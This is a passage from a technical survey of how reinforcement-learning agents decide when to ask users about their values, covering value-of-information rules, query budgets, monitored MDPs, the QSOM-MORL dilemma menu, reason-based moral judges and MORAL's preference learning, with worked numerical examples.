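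Whether the robot should ask an ethical question depends on a practical fact, namely whether it can hand over an object after being burnt. The margins are also small, 0.1 points in one column and 0.15 in another, and they depend on rewards that were assumed, not measured. A designer who reports that an agent "learned when to ask" should therefore vary the assumed rewards and the penalty for asking, and give the range over which the agent still asks.

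The calculation also covers only one decision. If the same fire broke out twice, one answer at even odds would be worth 0.8 under the published values and would still cost 0.5. Answers collected during training can inform thousands of later choices, so an agent that counts only the next choice will ask too few questions.

### Estimating the value of an answer

When the possible values and answers are too numerous to list, an agent can sample them. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a simple procedure for assistants based on language models:

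1. Find the action with the highest expected utility under the current belief.
2. For each candidate question, sample plausible replies, revise the belief for each reply, and find the best action under each revised belief.
3. Average the utilities of those actions, then subtract the utility from step 1 and the price of the question.
4. Ask the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise act.

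The assistant repeats these steps until no question is worth its price or it reaches a maximum number of questions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, REVOIR. A language model guesses what the user wants, scores each guess against the conversation, and simulates the user's answers. The model that simulates these answers differs from the simulated user in the tests, which guards against the inverse crime described earlier.

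In one test, the user had hidden preferences about household cooking tasks, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences when given examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a rule that kept asking until uncertainty fell below a threshold gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's but asked more questions. As in the Burning Room, reducing uncertainty is useful only when it could change the action.

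REVOIR also asked less often when users could correct its answer afterwards, because a correction supplies the same information. Relying on later corrections works for a wrong answer about a fact, but not for an agent that has already sent the robot into the fire.

The users in these experiments were simulated. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

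### Paying to see a reward

The same problem arises when observing rewards has a cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) studies an agent that receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it incurs a cost c. The agent tries to maximise the sum of all its rewards, seen and unseen, minus the total cost of observing them. In principle, it should observe a reward whenever the expected value of doing so exceeds c.

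Looking one observation ahead fails here too, because a single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so the agent values it at almost nothing and stops too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate m, the number of consecutive observations the second-best option would need to catch up with the best. The agent keeps requesting observations only while c · m is less than a designer-set constant times the loss it expects from committing to the option that currently looks best. With c = 2, m = 30 and the constant at 1, it requests another observation only if it expects to lose more than 60 by committing now.

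They also show that some rewards are never worth seeing. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the reward for that position can't improve play. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by asking about a harm that every available policy causes to the same degree. For the remaining states, one of their rules sets the number of observations at

N = k · E · VOI / c

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing the reward, and k sets how readily the agent pays. With k = 1, 1,000 episodes left, a gain of 0.05 per episode and a cost of 10, the agent looks five times.

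Rules based on the value of information did better in an environment where most states were unavoidable. In a chain of ten states, they requested too many observations and did worse than a method that simulated several query counts and picked the best. When the penalty for observing was large, never observing did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues say the experiments were too limited for a rigorous evaluation.

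*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state. An agent that plans this way can take into account what it will learn from several later observations, but the search is much larger.

In active reinforcement learning, an agent always sees the reward if it accepts the penalty for asking. But a person may be asleep, busy or unable to judge what happened. Monitored Markov decision processes cover these cases by adding a monitor, a second process that determines when the agent sees its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards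 if present.

The agent maximises the sum of the true reward and the monitor's reward, which is negative when observation is penalised. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but this incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off, because the agent earns the reward there even if it doesn't observe it. A trained agent that has stopped asking questions may therefore have learned all it needs.

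Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about rewards it may never see, but only after it has made a serious attempt to observe them. It spends some episodes looking for unseen rewards and the rest acting on what it knows. In one grid, the monitor that revealed rewards also subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward per step, and certain cells carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The agent learned to avoid those cells, while an earlier algorithm kept entering them. Even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the agent found the best cautious policy, though more slowly. Giving it a description of the monitor in advance cut the number of steps by 30%. Across 48 benchmarks, the agent beat the earlier algorithm on 43 and matched it on five.

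Assuming the worst seems a sensible default for harms that no user can judge, but it also rules out good actions whose results nobody can see. Two other assumptions make the method hard to apply to ethical questions. First, the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the correct reward or nothing. A simulated user could skip questions and still meet this condition, but it could not give wrong answers. Second, the algorithm counts visits to each state, which is impossible when a state consists of eleven continuous numbers, as in the energy example. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) addresses that problem by replacing the table of states with function approximation.

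### Spending a fixed budget

Many systems limit the number of questions an agent can ask instead of deducting reward for each one. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much reward to deduct, but each question still uses up one the agent could have asked later.

The simplest rule is to space the questions evenly over training. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid where it could rescue six lost people or spend time operating a fire extinguisher. The simulated user preferred whichever trajectory saved more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. The agent asked 25 questions over 6 million steps, or one every 240,000 steps. After ten questions it consistently saved everyone but spent too little time at the extinguisher, and it needed all 25 to match the user's priorities closely. These results are averages of three runs.

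Changing when the agent asks its questions may not help much. Lee and colleagues compared spreading a fixed number of questions evenly over training with asking more of them early or more of them late. Neither alternative gave a large gain in most of their robot tasks.

Research on action advising, in which a teacher tells the agent what to do, makes a stronger case for asking early. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that using the whole advice budget at the start works very well when the budget is small, because good early experience stabilises the agent's value estimates. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) found this approach dangerous with large budgets.

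Answers about values differ from advice about actions, though. An agent that can't yet rescue anyone has no rescue to compare with fighting the fire, so it may learn little about the trade-off from its early questions. It makes sense to save some questions until the agent is competent enough to face real conflicts.

**Uncertainty thresholds.** An agent can also ask when it is unsure. Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Some Supervision Required*, give the agent access to a second policy that suggests actions. For both its own action and the suggested one, the agent adds its uncertainty to its value estimate. It follows the suggestion if

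k = (upper estimate for the suggestion − upper estimate for its own action) / value of its own action

is at least λ, which is usually 1. Suppose the agent values its own action at 4, with an uncertainty of 1, and the suggestion at 3, with an uncertainty of 6. The upper estimates are 5 and 9, so k = 1 and the agent follows the suggestion.

With a good adviser, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in about 15% of the training steps it otherwise needed. A poor adviser slowed it down slightly. But the rule doesn't reduce the number of questions, because the agent needs a suggestion at every step before it can compute k. To ask fewer questions, the agent would need a measure of uncertainty that it can compute before asking.

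A threshold for ethical questions should also be based on uncertainty about the user's weights, measured from the posterior over them. Better value estimates don't reduce this uncertainty, as in the choice between a1 and a3. Even with the right posterior, the threshold can trigger questions whose answers wouldn't change the action.

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) have the agent ask when learning stalls. Their method, SPARQ, tracks a measure of progress such as the average return or the distance to the goal. The agent asks if this measure has worsened by more than a set threshold or hasn't improved for P steps, as long as it has budget left and a cooldown since its last question has passed. They suggest setting P at one to two times the median episode length and adjusting the cooldown until the rate of questions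 fits the budget.

SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. When the agent asked, a simulated expert chose the action.

| Rule | Final success | Budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ matched constant asking with half the questions, but so did random asking, with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and a higher return. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, and report that SPARQ learned faster and spaced its questions more smoothly. The result is still weak evidence for progress-aware querying. The agent that asked at every step used only 1.33 questions per success, which implies that most episodes lasted one or two steps, so the timing of questions could make little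 difference.

Under SPARQ, an agent asks when its progress stalls, so an agent with the wrong weights for an ethical trade-off can progress steadily towards behaviour the user would reject without being prompted to ask. Progress also stops when the agent has finished learning, so it may ask questions it no longer needs. Muraleedharan and J H suggest switching off questions once the success rate stays high.

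### What a question costs a person

A single cost per question combines several costs that can be modeled separately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that ask the same person, with separate costs for notifying the person, for the time the person takes to answer, and for each period in which a task remains unfinished. An agent can also search old records for the answer, at a cost. If the answer is in the records with probability 0.6, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two, so at some point asking becomes the better choice.

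An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that scores each agent's question separately is optimal, because answering one question delays the answers to the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules.

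Their model assumes that every answer is correct, which is a strong assumption for questions about values. Its list of costs is still useful for training with a simulated user. A simulated user replies immediately and isn't disrupted by interruptions, so the designer has to add the costs of interruption and waiting by hand for the agent to learn when to ask a person.

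## Recognising a dilemma and offering the user a choice

In QSOM-MORL, the system that Chaput and colleagues built for the energy example, the user states in advance how well an action must do on each objective, and the agent asks only when no action meets that standard. It then offers a short list of actions, and the user picks one and specifies the range of situations in which the agent should repeat the choice without asking. QSOM-MORL uses neither a penalty for asking nor probabilities over the user's values, both of which an agent would need to calculate whether each question is worth asking.

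The method has two phases. In the bootstrap phase, the agent explores and learns its value estimates without a user. In the deployment phase, the estimates stay fixed while the agent looks for dilemmas and presents them to the user.

### Finding actions worth offering

A menu is useful only if its actions make different trade-offs, and an agent that explores with one set of weights tends to find actions that make similar ones. Chaput and colleagues therefore train one more learner than there are objectives, and they call these learners exploration profiles. For the four energy objectives, one profile gives every objective a weight of 0.25. Each of the other four gives 0.9 to one objective and about 0.033 to each of the rest.

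A profile takes an action j it already has, changes the action's six numbers slightly at random, and tries the result in the simulator. It moves the stored action towards the changed version if

ρ · r + γ · max ρ · Q(s′, j′) > ρ · Q(s, j)

Here ρ is the profile's list of weights, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The small weights ensure that improvements in the other scores still count. Suppose a change leaves well-being at 0.8 and raises the other three scores from 0.3 to 0.4. If all the weight were on well-being, the total would stay the same, but with weights of 0.033 on the other three, it rises by about 0.01 and the change is kept.

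The estimates also have to be comparable. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, the chapter of Chaput's thesis on this method, gives the example of a well-tested action with estimates [0.8, 0.7] and another, tried once, with [1, 0.3]. These look like a trade-off, but if the single try was lucky and the second action's true values are [0.75, 0.3], the first action dominates, and more exploration would have settled the question without asking the user. The agent therefore always tries the action it has tried least in the current state. Under this rule, the standard deviation in the number of tries per action within a state averaged 0.4, compared with 2.4 when the agent chose at random.

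### Thresholds

Value estimates grow as training goes on, so a user can learn little from an estimate of 6 alone. QSOM-MORL keeps a second table of theoretical maximums, which it updates in the same way but as if every reward had been the maximum. Dividing the estimate by the theoretical maximum gives a ratio between 0 and 1. For example, an estimate of 6 is good after 5,000 steps if the theoretical maximum is 7, but mediocre after 10,000 steps if the maximum has risen to 11.

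The user sets a threshold for each objective, which is the lowest ratio they will accept. The agent faces a dilemma if no action meets every threshold. The table applies this test to the three actions from the first section, assuming a maximum of 5 for every value. The thresholds are in the same order as the columns.

| Action | Well-being | Equity | Ecology | Affordability | Thresholds 50, 75, 50, 60% | Thresholds 70, 75, 50, 60% |
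|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% | Passes | Fails on well-being |
| a2 | 20% | 40% | 70% | 60% | Fails on well-being and equity | Fails on well-being and equity |
| a3 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 60% | Fails on equity | Fails on equity |

Under the first set of thresholds, the agent takes a1 and asks nothing. Under the second, every action fails and the agent asks.

An acceptable action may not be the one the user prefers. The simulated user with a weight of 0.4 on well-being prefers a3, but with the first set of thresholds the agent never asks for its preference. When several actions pass, the agent takes the one with the highest sum of estimates. If all four thresholds were 50%, a1 and a3 would both pass and tie at 13.5, and the agent would choose between them arbitrarily despite the real trade-off. Low thresholds therefore make the agent weight the objectives equally,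 which the method was meant to avoid. The thesis chapter recommends setting thresholds too high rather than too low, because too many questions are a burden but don't lead the agent to act against the user's preferences.

Users can also set alternative conditions for an acceptable action. In an example from Chaput and colleagues, a user accepts actions that score at least 60% on both of two values, or at least 80% on the first and 50% on the second. An action that scores 90% and 50% fails the first condition but meets the second, so it is acceptable.

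Chaput first defined a dilemma, without thresholds, as any situation that offered more than one Pareto-optimal action. Every situation met this definition, so the agent would have asked the user at every step. For example, an action scoring [0.900001, 0, 0, 0] is not dominated by one scoring 0.9 on all four values, because it is a millionth higher on the first.

Thresholds also have a weakness, because an action can miss one for reasons unrelated to a conflict of values. The theoretical maximum assumes a perfect reward at every step, which may be impossible when the local grid has no energy. The agent may also have learned badly. In the table, a1 exactly meets the affordability threshold. If more training lowered all three affordability estimates from 3 to 2.9, the agent would start asking the user, although the trade-off between a1 and a3 would be unchanged.

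### The menu and the context

Before asking the user, the agent shortens the list by removing dominated actions, which eliminates a2. It then looks for pairs of actions whose six settings all differ by less than 3%, such as drawing 600 or 590 watt-hours, and keeps one of each pair. This filter compares what the actions do and ignores their estimates. Two very different actions with equal estimates therefore both stay on the list, since the user may care about a difference that the rewards don't measure.

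The screen shows the current situation and charts of each remaining action's settings and estimates. The user picks an action and defines the context in which it applies by setting a lower and an upper bound for each of the eleven observations. Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, gives a simplified example with only two observations, where the hour is between 6 and 9 and the available energy is between 2,000 and 5,000. If a dilemma arises at 8 o'clock with 4,000 available, the agent repeats the stored choice because both values are within the bounds. At 10 o'clock, the agent would ask the user again unless another context applied.

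Drawing these bounds is demanding for the user, and Chaput first tried two automatic methods. One treated situations as the same if all five exploration profiles assigned them to the same states. Over 10,000 steps this produced 1,826 groups, too many to ask the user about. The other, a clustering algorithm, kept creating new groups because successive dilemmas were so far apart by its distance measure. Chaput could have adjusted that measure, but feared the resulting groups would mean nothing to the user, who might care whether comfort is 49% or 50% but not about a minute's difference at 2 a.m.

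### The smart-grid experiment

Chaput and colleagues tested the two phases separately. After 10,000 steps of exploration, they drew 20 random sets of weights, ran one agent with each, and recorded its average reward on each objective, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every agent came close to a perfect score on at least one objective. One scored about 0.8 on well-being and affordability but only about 0.4 on equity, so the agents had found trade-offs during exploration.

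However, all 20 agents stayed near 0.2 on the environmental objective. The hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the agents cover together, was 0.103 out of a possible 1. It could hardly have exceeded 0.2 with environmental scores that low, even if the agents had done perfectly on every other objective.

In the second test, one of the authors played the user for another 10,000 steps and defined 42 contexts, most of them in the first 50 steps. Each context covered about 238 steps on average. The first covered only the opening step, when most observations still had default values, while the second and third covered roughly 400 and 800 dilemmas. The five profiles each supplied nine actions per step, 45 in all. Removing dominated actions left between 5 and 28, with a mean of 16, and removing near-duplicates left between 2 and 7, with a mean of 4.

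This shows that the questions can tail off quickly, but the only user had helped design the system. According to the thesis chapter, all 10,000 steps were dilemmas, probably because the thresholds were too high for any action to meet. Chaput reasonably calls this a worst case for the number of questions. But because the agent never had an acceptable action to take, the run didn't test whether thresholds can separate dilemmas from easy decisions.

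The environmental scores may explain part of this. If the best available action reaches only about 20% on ecology, any higher threshold turns every situation into a dilemma, and the menu contains no good ecological option. A designer should therefore count how often each threshold goes unmet. If one goes unmet in almost every situation, the first things to check are the agent's learning and the threshold itself.

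To test the method without people, Chaput proposed three simulated users with fixed rules, though the chapter reports no results for them. They behave quite differently when choosing between a1 and a3:

- The "flexible ecologist" picks the best action for ecology among those that keep well-being above a threshold. With that threshold at 60%, it picks a1. At 70%, only a3 qualifies.
- The "activist ecologist" picks the best action for well-being among those that keep ecology above a threshold. It picks a1 at 60% and a3 at 50%.
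- The "contextualized budget" user favours affordability by day and well-being at night. At night it picks a3. By day the two actions tie, so the designer has to add a rule for ties.

These rules are only half of what QSOM-MORL requires. A simulated user must also set the bounds of each context, and the number of questions depends heavily on how wide those bounds are.

### What follows from storing a choice

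The agent stores the user's answer in a table that pairs contexts with actions. It doesn't use the answer to update its value estimates or to infer the user's weights. QSOM-MORL therefore needs no model of how the user answers, which avoids the errors a wrong model would introduce.

The table is also easy to read. A user who wonders why the heating was off at 7 a.m. can find the context and the choice that caused it. To revise the choice, the user replaces the action or moves a bound, with no retraining. However, the agent does not generalise from a choice to other contexts, so an answer that favours well-being on a winter morning has no effect on what the agent does that evening.

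A stored choice can also break a plan. Each value estimate assumes that the agent will later act well by the standards of the profile that learned it. Suppose the agent can save battery power in the afternoon, which earns 1 for comfort now and allows 4 in the evening. With a discount of 0.9, saving is worth 4.6. Using the power at once earns 3 now and 1 in the evening, which is worth 3.9. The user sees these figures and chooses to save. But if a choice stored for an evening context makes the agent sell the saved power, evening comfort is only 1, and saving is worth 1.9.

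After people who tried the system asked to edit actions directly, Chaput raised this problem in 2025 but did not solve it. One remedy is to hold the stored choices fixed and re-estimate the values in the simulator, so that the menu shows what will actually follow.

The danger is well established in planning. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a car that prioritises travel time on a highway and smooth surfaces in a construction zone. If a planner works out a policy for each context separately and then joins them, the car can circle between contexts and never reach its destination.

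Their algorithm detects this by giving a reward of 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere, then calculating the value of every state under the joined policy. A value of zero means the car can't reach the destination from that state. To repair the policy, the algorithm keeps the actions in the more important contexts and recalculates the others, bringing in the next most important context if the conflict persists. It finds a conflict-free policy whenever one exists. The energy problem has no destination, so a designer would need a different test of failure, such as an empty battery at the coldest hour.

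Thresholds can cause a similar fault without any stored choices. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) examines an agent that rules out actions below a threshold at each state of a two-stage journey. The agent makes the same choice at the second stage whatever it did at the first, so it can't offset a risk at one stage with caution at the other. QSOM-MORL also applies its thresholds one state at a time.

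If the bounds on a choice are too wide, the agent applies it to situations where the user might have chosen differently, and does so without asking. For example, if a user restricts the hour but leaves the battery level open, a choice made with a full battery also applies with an empty one. Wide bounds are hard to avoid with eleven observations. If situations were spread evenly, 42 equal boxes could cover them all only if each spanned at least 71% of the range of every observation. Real situations cluster, so the paper's bounds may have been narrower, but a user who wants few questions still has a reason to set them wide.

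The agent reuses the stored action without checking whether it would still be offered to the user. In a wide context, another action may now dominate the stored one, or even be acceptable on every value. The second case is safe, since the agent looks for acceptable actions before it consults the contexts. In the first case, the agent could reuse a dominated action, and a simple safeguard would be to ask the user again. Designers also need a rule for overlapping contexts that store different choices.

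Storing a more general instruction avoids some of these problems. The thesis chapter suggests rules such as "choose the action that maximises well-being", which would still work if the available actions changed. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that translates spoken preferences into readable rules tied to a context, and then into weights for the robot's policy. The user can still inspect the rules, and the weights can influence all the robot's movements rather than replacing a single action.

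### Reasons and priorities instead of choices

A reason can apply in situations that look nothing alike, so it is a more general answer than a choice from a menu. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) developed a proposal from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and built an agent that learns from reasons. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may collide with people and push them off, and other people may fall into the water and drown.

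The agent starts with no moral rules. A "moral judge" watches what it does and stays silent unless the agent violates an obligation. The judge then names the obligation and the fact that gives rise to it, for example "rescue" and "there is a person in the water". The agent learns as follows:

1. It adds the rule "if there is a person in the water, rescue them", unless it already has it.
2. It ranks this rule above the rules it had just acted on.
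3. When two rules conflict later, it follows the higher one. If it has no ranking for them, it picks at random and may receive another correction.

Some obligations, such as not pushing people, rule out certain actions while the agent continues its delivery. Others, such as rescuing someone, switch the agent to a separately trained policy until it has fulfilled the obligation.

In the experiments, the judge was a simulated user with fixed rules and priorities. It taught the agent that rescuing people took priority over not pushing anyone off the bridge. After 100 episodes of feedback, Dargasz ran 1,000 test episodes. The agent always delivered its package, and it rescued someone in all 631 episodes in which a person fell in. It also pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, which matches the number of episodes in which the two duties conflicted and shows that it had learned to follow the judge's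 priority every time.

An agent trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives did better on these counts. It carried out rescues in all 874 episodes that called for one and pushed nobody, because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. Dargasz argues that this relied on a drowning time specific to the simulation, which the judge was assumed not to know. A related test gives this objection some support. When the place where people fell in was moved, the weighted agent made only 61 rescues in 791 episodes and needed complete retraining, while the reason-based agent needed only a new rescue policy.

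But a fixed priority does not change with the odds. Dargasz repeatedly started the agent in the conflict, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person into the water. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed a rescue in 761 of 1,000 trials and pushed someone in during 456. At 30%, rescues fell to 413, while pushes barely changed, at 450. A person who knew these figures might well reverse the priority, but the agent's rules cannot include probabilities, so the description "There is a person in the water" is as coarse as a context with wide bounds.

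The judge and the agent can also agree on a reason but disagree about what it requires. The judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue whoever had fallen in first. The agent had learned only to avoid actually pushing people, and it rescued the nearest person first. The judge kept objecting even when the agent had the right rules in the right order. These objections changed only the rules, so they could not correct the agent's behaviour.

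The two systems also make different demands on a user. QSOM-MORL asks before it acts, and the user can do something else between questions. The moral judge has to watch every action and objects only afterwards, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be too late to save a real person from drowning. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues keep this form of feedback in a later design, illustrated with an AI therapy assistant. Their "Moral Advisor" reports that an action was impermissible, gives the reason, and names what it expected instead.

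A user's change of mind is harder to handle when the agent learns reasons than when it stores choices. Dargasz's update procedure adds rankings but has no step for removing them. If the judge first ranked rescue above not pushing and later reversed the order, the agent would hold both rankings at once. A designer who expects users to reconsider would have to add a way to withdraw the old ranking.

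## Choosing comparisons and turning the answers into a reward

A stored choice applies only in the context the user specified. If the agent instead uses an answer to estimate how much weight the user gives each value, one question can change its behaviour wherever the same values conflict. MORAL, the system that Peschl and colleagues tested in the grid with lost people and a fire extinguisher, shows the user two trajectories, asks which is better, and updates its estimate of the weights.

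### How MORAL learns

MORAL can learn the objectives from demonstrations, which are recordings of people or other agents behaving as they think right. It keeps each group's demonstrations separate and proceeds as follows:

1. For each group, it trains an agent to imitate the demonstrations, together with a classifier that tries to tell the imitation from the original. The classifier contains a reward function, which comes to give high rewards for behaviour typical of that group.
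2. It divides each learned reward by the total that the imitating agent earns, so that the groups' rewards have similar scales. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.
3. It starts from a prior in which no weight is negative and all combinations up to a fixed overall size are equally probable.
4. It trains the agent on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average of each weight under its current beliefs.
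5. While the agent trains, it samples pairs of recent trajectories, scores each pair as a possible question, and keeps the best one.
6. At fixed intervals it asks the user about that pair, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and returns to step 4 with new average weights.

Using the average weights in step 4 makes sense because a trajectory's average score over all possible weights equals its score under the average weights. The agent therefore maximises its expected score, given its current beliefs. If every reward comes from demonstrations and the agent also earns a bonus for varied behaviour, the resulting policy is a compromise between the groups. Peschl and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest to the groups' behaviour on a weighted average, so giving a group more weight moves the agent's behaviour towards that group's.

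The average doesn't show how uncertain the agent is, though. An agent that is sure two values count equally trains on the same reward as an agent that thinks only one of them matters but doesn't know which.

### One answer, worked through

Suppose there are two objectives whose weights sum to 1. The weight of the first is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The user compares a trajectory with rewards (2, 0) to one with rewards (0, 2) and prefers the first. MORAL uses the Bradley-Terry formula to interpret the answer.

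| First weight | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (0, 2) | Probability of this answer | Probability of the weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Each value in the last column is the probability of the answer times the prior of one third, rescaled so that the column adds up to 1. The mean first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.61, which changes the agent's choice between (3, 0) and (0, 4), a pair the user never saw. The agent would have picked (0, 4) before the answer, by 2 to 1.5, but afterwards it picks (3, 0), by 1.82 to 1.57.

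The size of the rewards determines how much one answer counts. If the trajectories had earned (20, 0) and (0, 20), the same answer would have almost ruled out the weight of 0.2 and raised the mean to 0.70. A single mistaken answer could then skew the estimate in a way that would be hard to undo even with many correct answers, so MORAL rescales the rewards in step 2.

With more objectives and continuous weights, the agent can't list every combination, so it samples from the posterior. To make sampling easier, Peschl and colleagues' program replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with the smaller of 1 and exp(d), where d is the preferred trajectory's score minus the other's. In the example, this gives 0.30, 1 and 1 for the three weights, and a mean weight of 0.59. The shortcut penalises weights that predicted the opposite answer, but it doesn't distinguish weights that predicted the right answer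 from weights that scored both trajectories equally.

### Which pair to show

MORAL scores a pair of trajectories, i and j, by

score = min( E[1 − P(i over j)], E[1 − P(j over i)] )

where E is the average over the agent's current beliefs about the weights. Each term measures how much probability one of the two answers would remove from the possible weights before rescaling. The rule takes the less informative answer and looks for the pair where even that answer removes a lot. Researchers call this approach volume removal.

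The two terms always add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 whenever the agent considers both answers equally likely. This happens when some weights strongly favour one trajectory and others strongly favour the other, which makes the question useful. But it also happens when the two trajectories are identical, and then the agent learns nothing from the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a set of identical options always gets the top score under volume removal.

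They proposed choosing questions by information gain instead:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given the weights)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the weights are known, which is high when the user finds the options hard to tell apart. The best question is one that the user finds easy to answer but whose answer the agent can't predict.

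For the three equally likely weights in the example, the two rules give these values:

| Pair | MORAL's score | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.146 |
| (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 0.50 | 0.549 |
| (2, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.38 | 0.010 |
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0 |

Both rules give a low value to the third pair, where one option dominates the other, but only information gain distinguishes among the remaining three. After the first answer, the agent predicts that the user will prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2), so MORAL's score for that pair drops to 0.40, while its score for a pair of identical options stays at 0.50. MORAL's rule now ranks the useless question above the useful one, although repeating the useful one would still yield 0.12 bits of information.

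In practice, MORAL chooses among randomly sampled pairs from the agent's experience, and exact ties are rare among them. Bıyık and colleagues similarly say that volume removal often works for robots because the search fails to find the question the rule ranks highest. Near-ties should become more common as training makes the agent's behaviour more consistent, so a designer who reuses the rule should at least exclude pairs with nearly equal rewards. The shortcut formula would also remove the flaw, since it gives identical pairs a score of 0, but Peschl and colleagues describe it only as a way to compute the posterior.

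Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a robot learning how fast to move. If it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, it may ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could answer. In simulations of four robot tasks, each with 100 sets of hidden weights, agents learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on volume-removal questions, but only slightly fewer than on random ones.

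A small user study supports these results. Fifteen participants answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 participants answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. They had ranked the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so people without that preparation might find the questions harder.

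Information gain also gives a stopping rule. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's gain and stops when no question has a positive result. If (2, 0) against (0, 2) were the only available question and its penalty were 0.13 bits, the agent would ask once and then stop. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the agent only needs to look one question ahead to decide when to stop, because no later question can be expected to yield more than the best question does now.

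But the rule measures how many bits the agent learns rather than how much its decisions improve, so, like an uncertainty threshold, it can prompt questions whose answers wouldn't change the action. The burden of interrupting the user also has to be expressed in bits, and it isn't obvious what that would mean to the user.

Some systems ask about one objective at a time, such as which of two replies is more honest, so they must choose both an objective and a pair of replies. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scores each combination by how strongly the objective is expected to change the policy on that pair, then lowers the score if earlier questions about the same objective were similar. In the simplest case, a pair that scores 1 would score about 0.71 if repeated for the same objective, but still 1 for a different objective. The same pair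 can therefore be worth showing twice, once for honesty and once for helpfulness.

Adikari and colleagues got only a modest improvement from choosing pairs by uncertainty rather than at random. When a program supplies the answers, random pairs may be good enough.

### How MORAL performed with simulated users

In the extinguisher experiment, called Emergency, the simulated user always put saving people ahead of time at the extinguisher. Weights can still reproduce this rule because the extinguisher earns 0.1 per step for at most 75 steps, or 7.5 in total. If each rescue earned 1, any weight on rescues more than 7.5 times the weight on the extinguisher would produce the same answer as the rule in every comparison.

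Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. The 2017 method trains a single reward network from comparisons alone.

| Method | Answers | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single reward model | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

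Both agents saved nearly everyone, but the one with a single reward model largely neglected the fire. Peschl and colleagues suggest that its network, which has to represent both goals, lost what it had learned about the fire when it was updated to save more people.

The second experiment, Delivery, used a larger grid with more objectives. In 50 steps, the agent could deliver packages to 12 places, help 12 people and clean 12 dirty tiles, while trying not to step on eight vases. One group of demonstrations showed an agent helping people, and the other showed an agent cleaning. Both agents avoided the vases. A hand-written reward covered deliveries and ignored vases.

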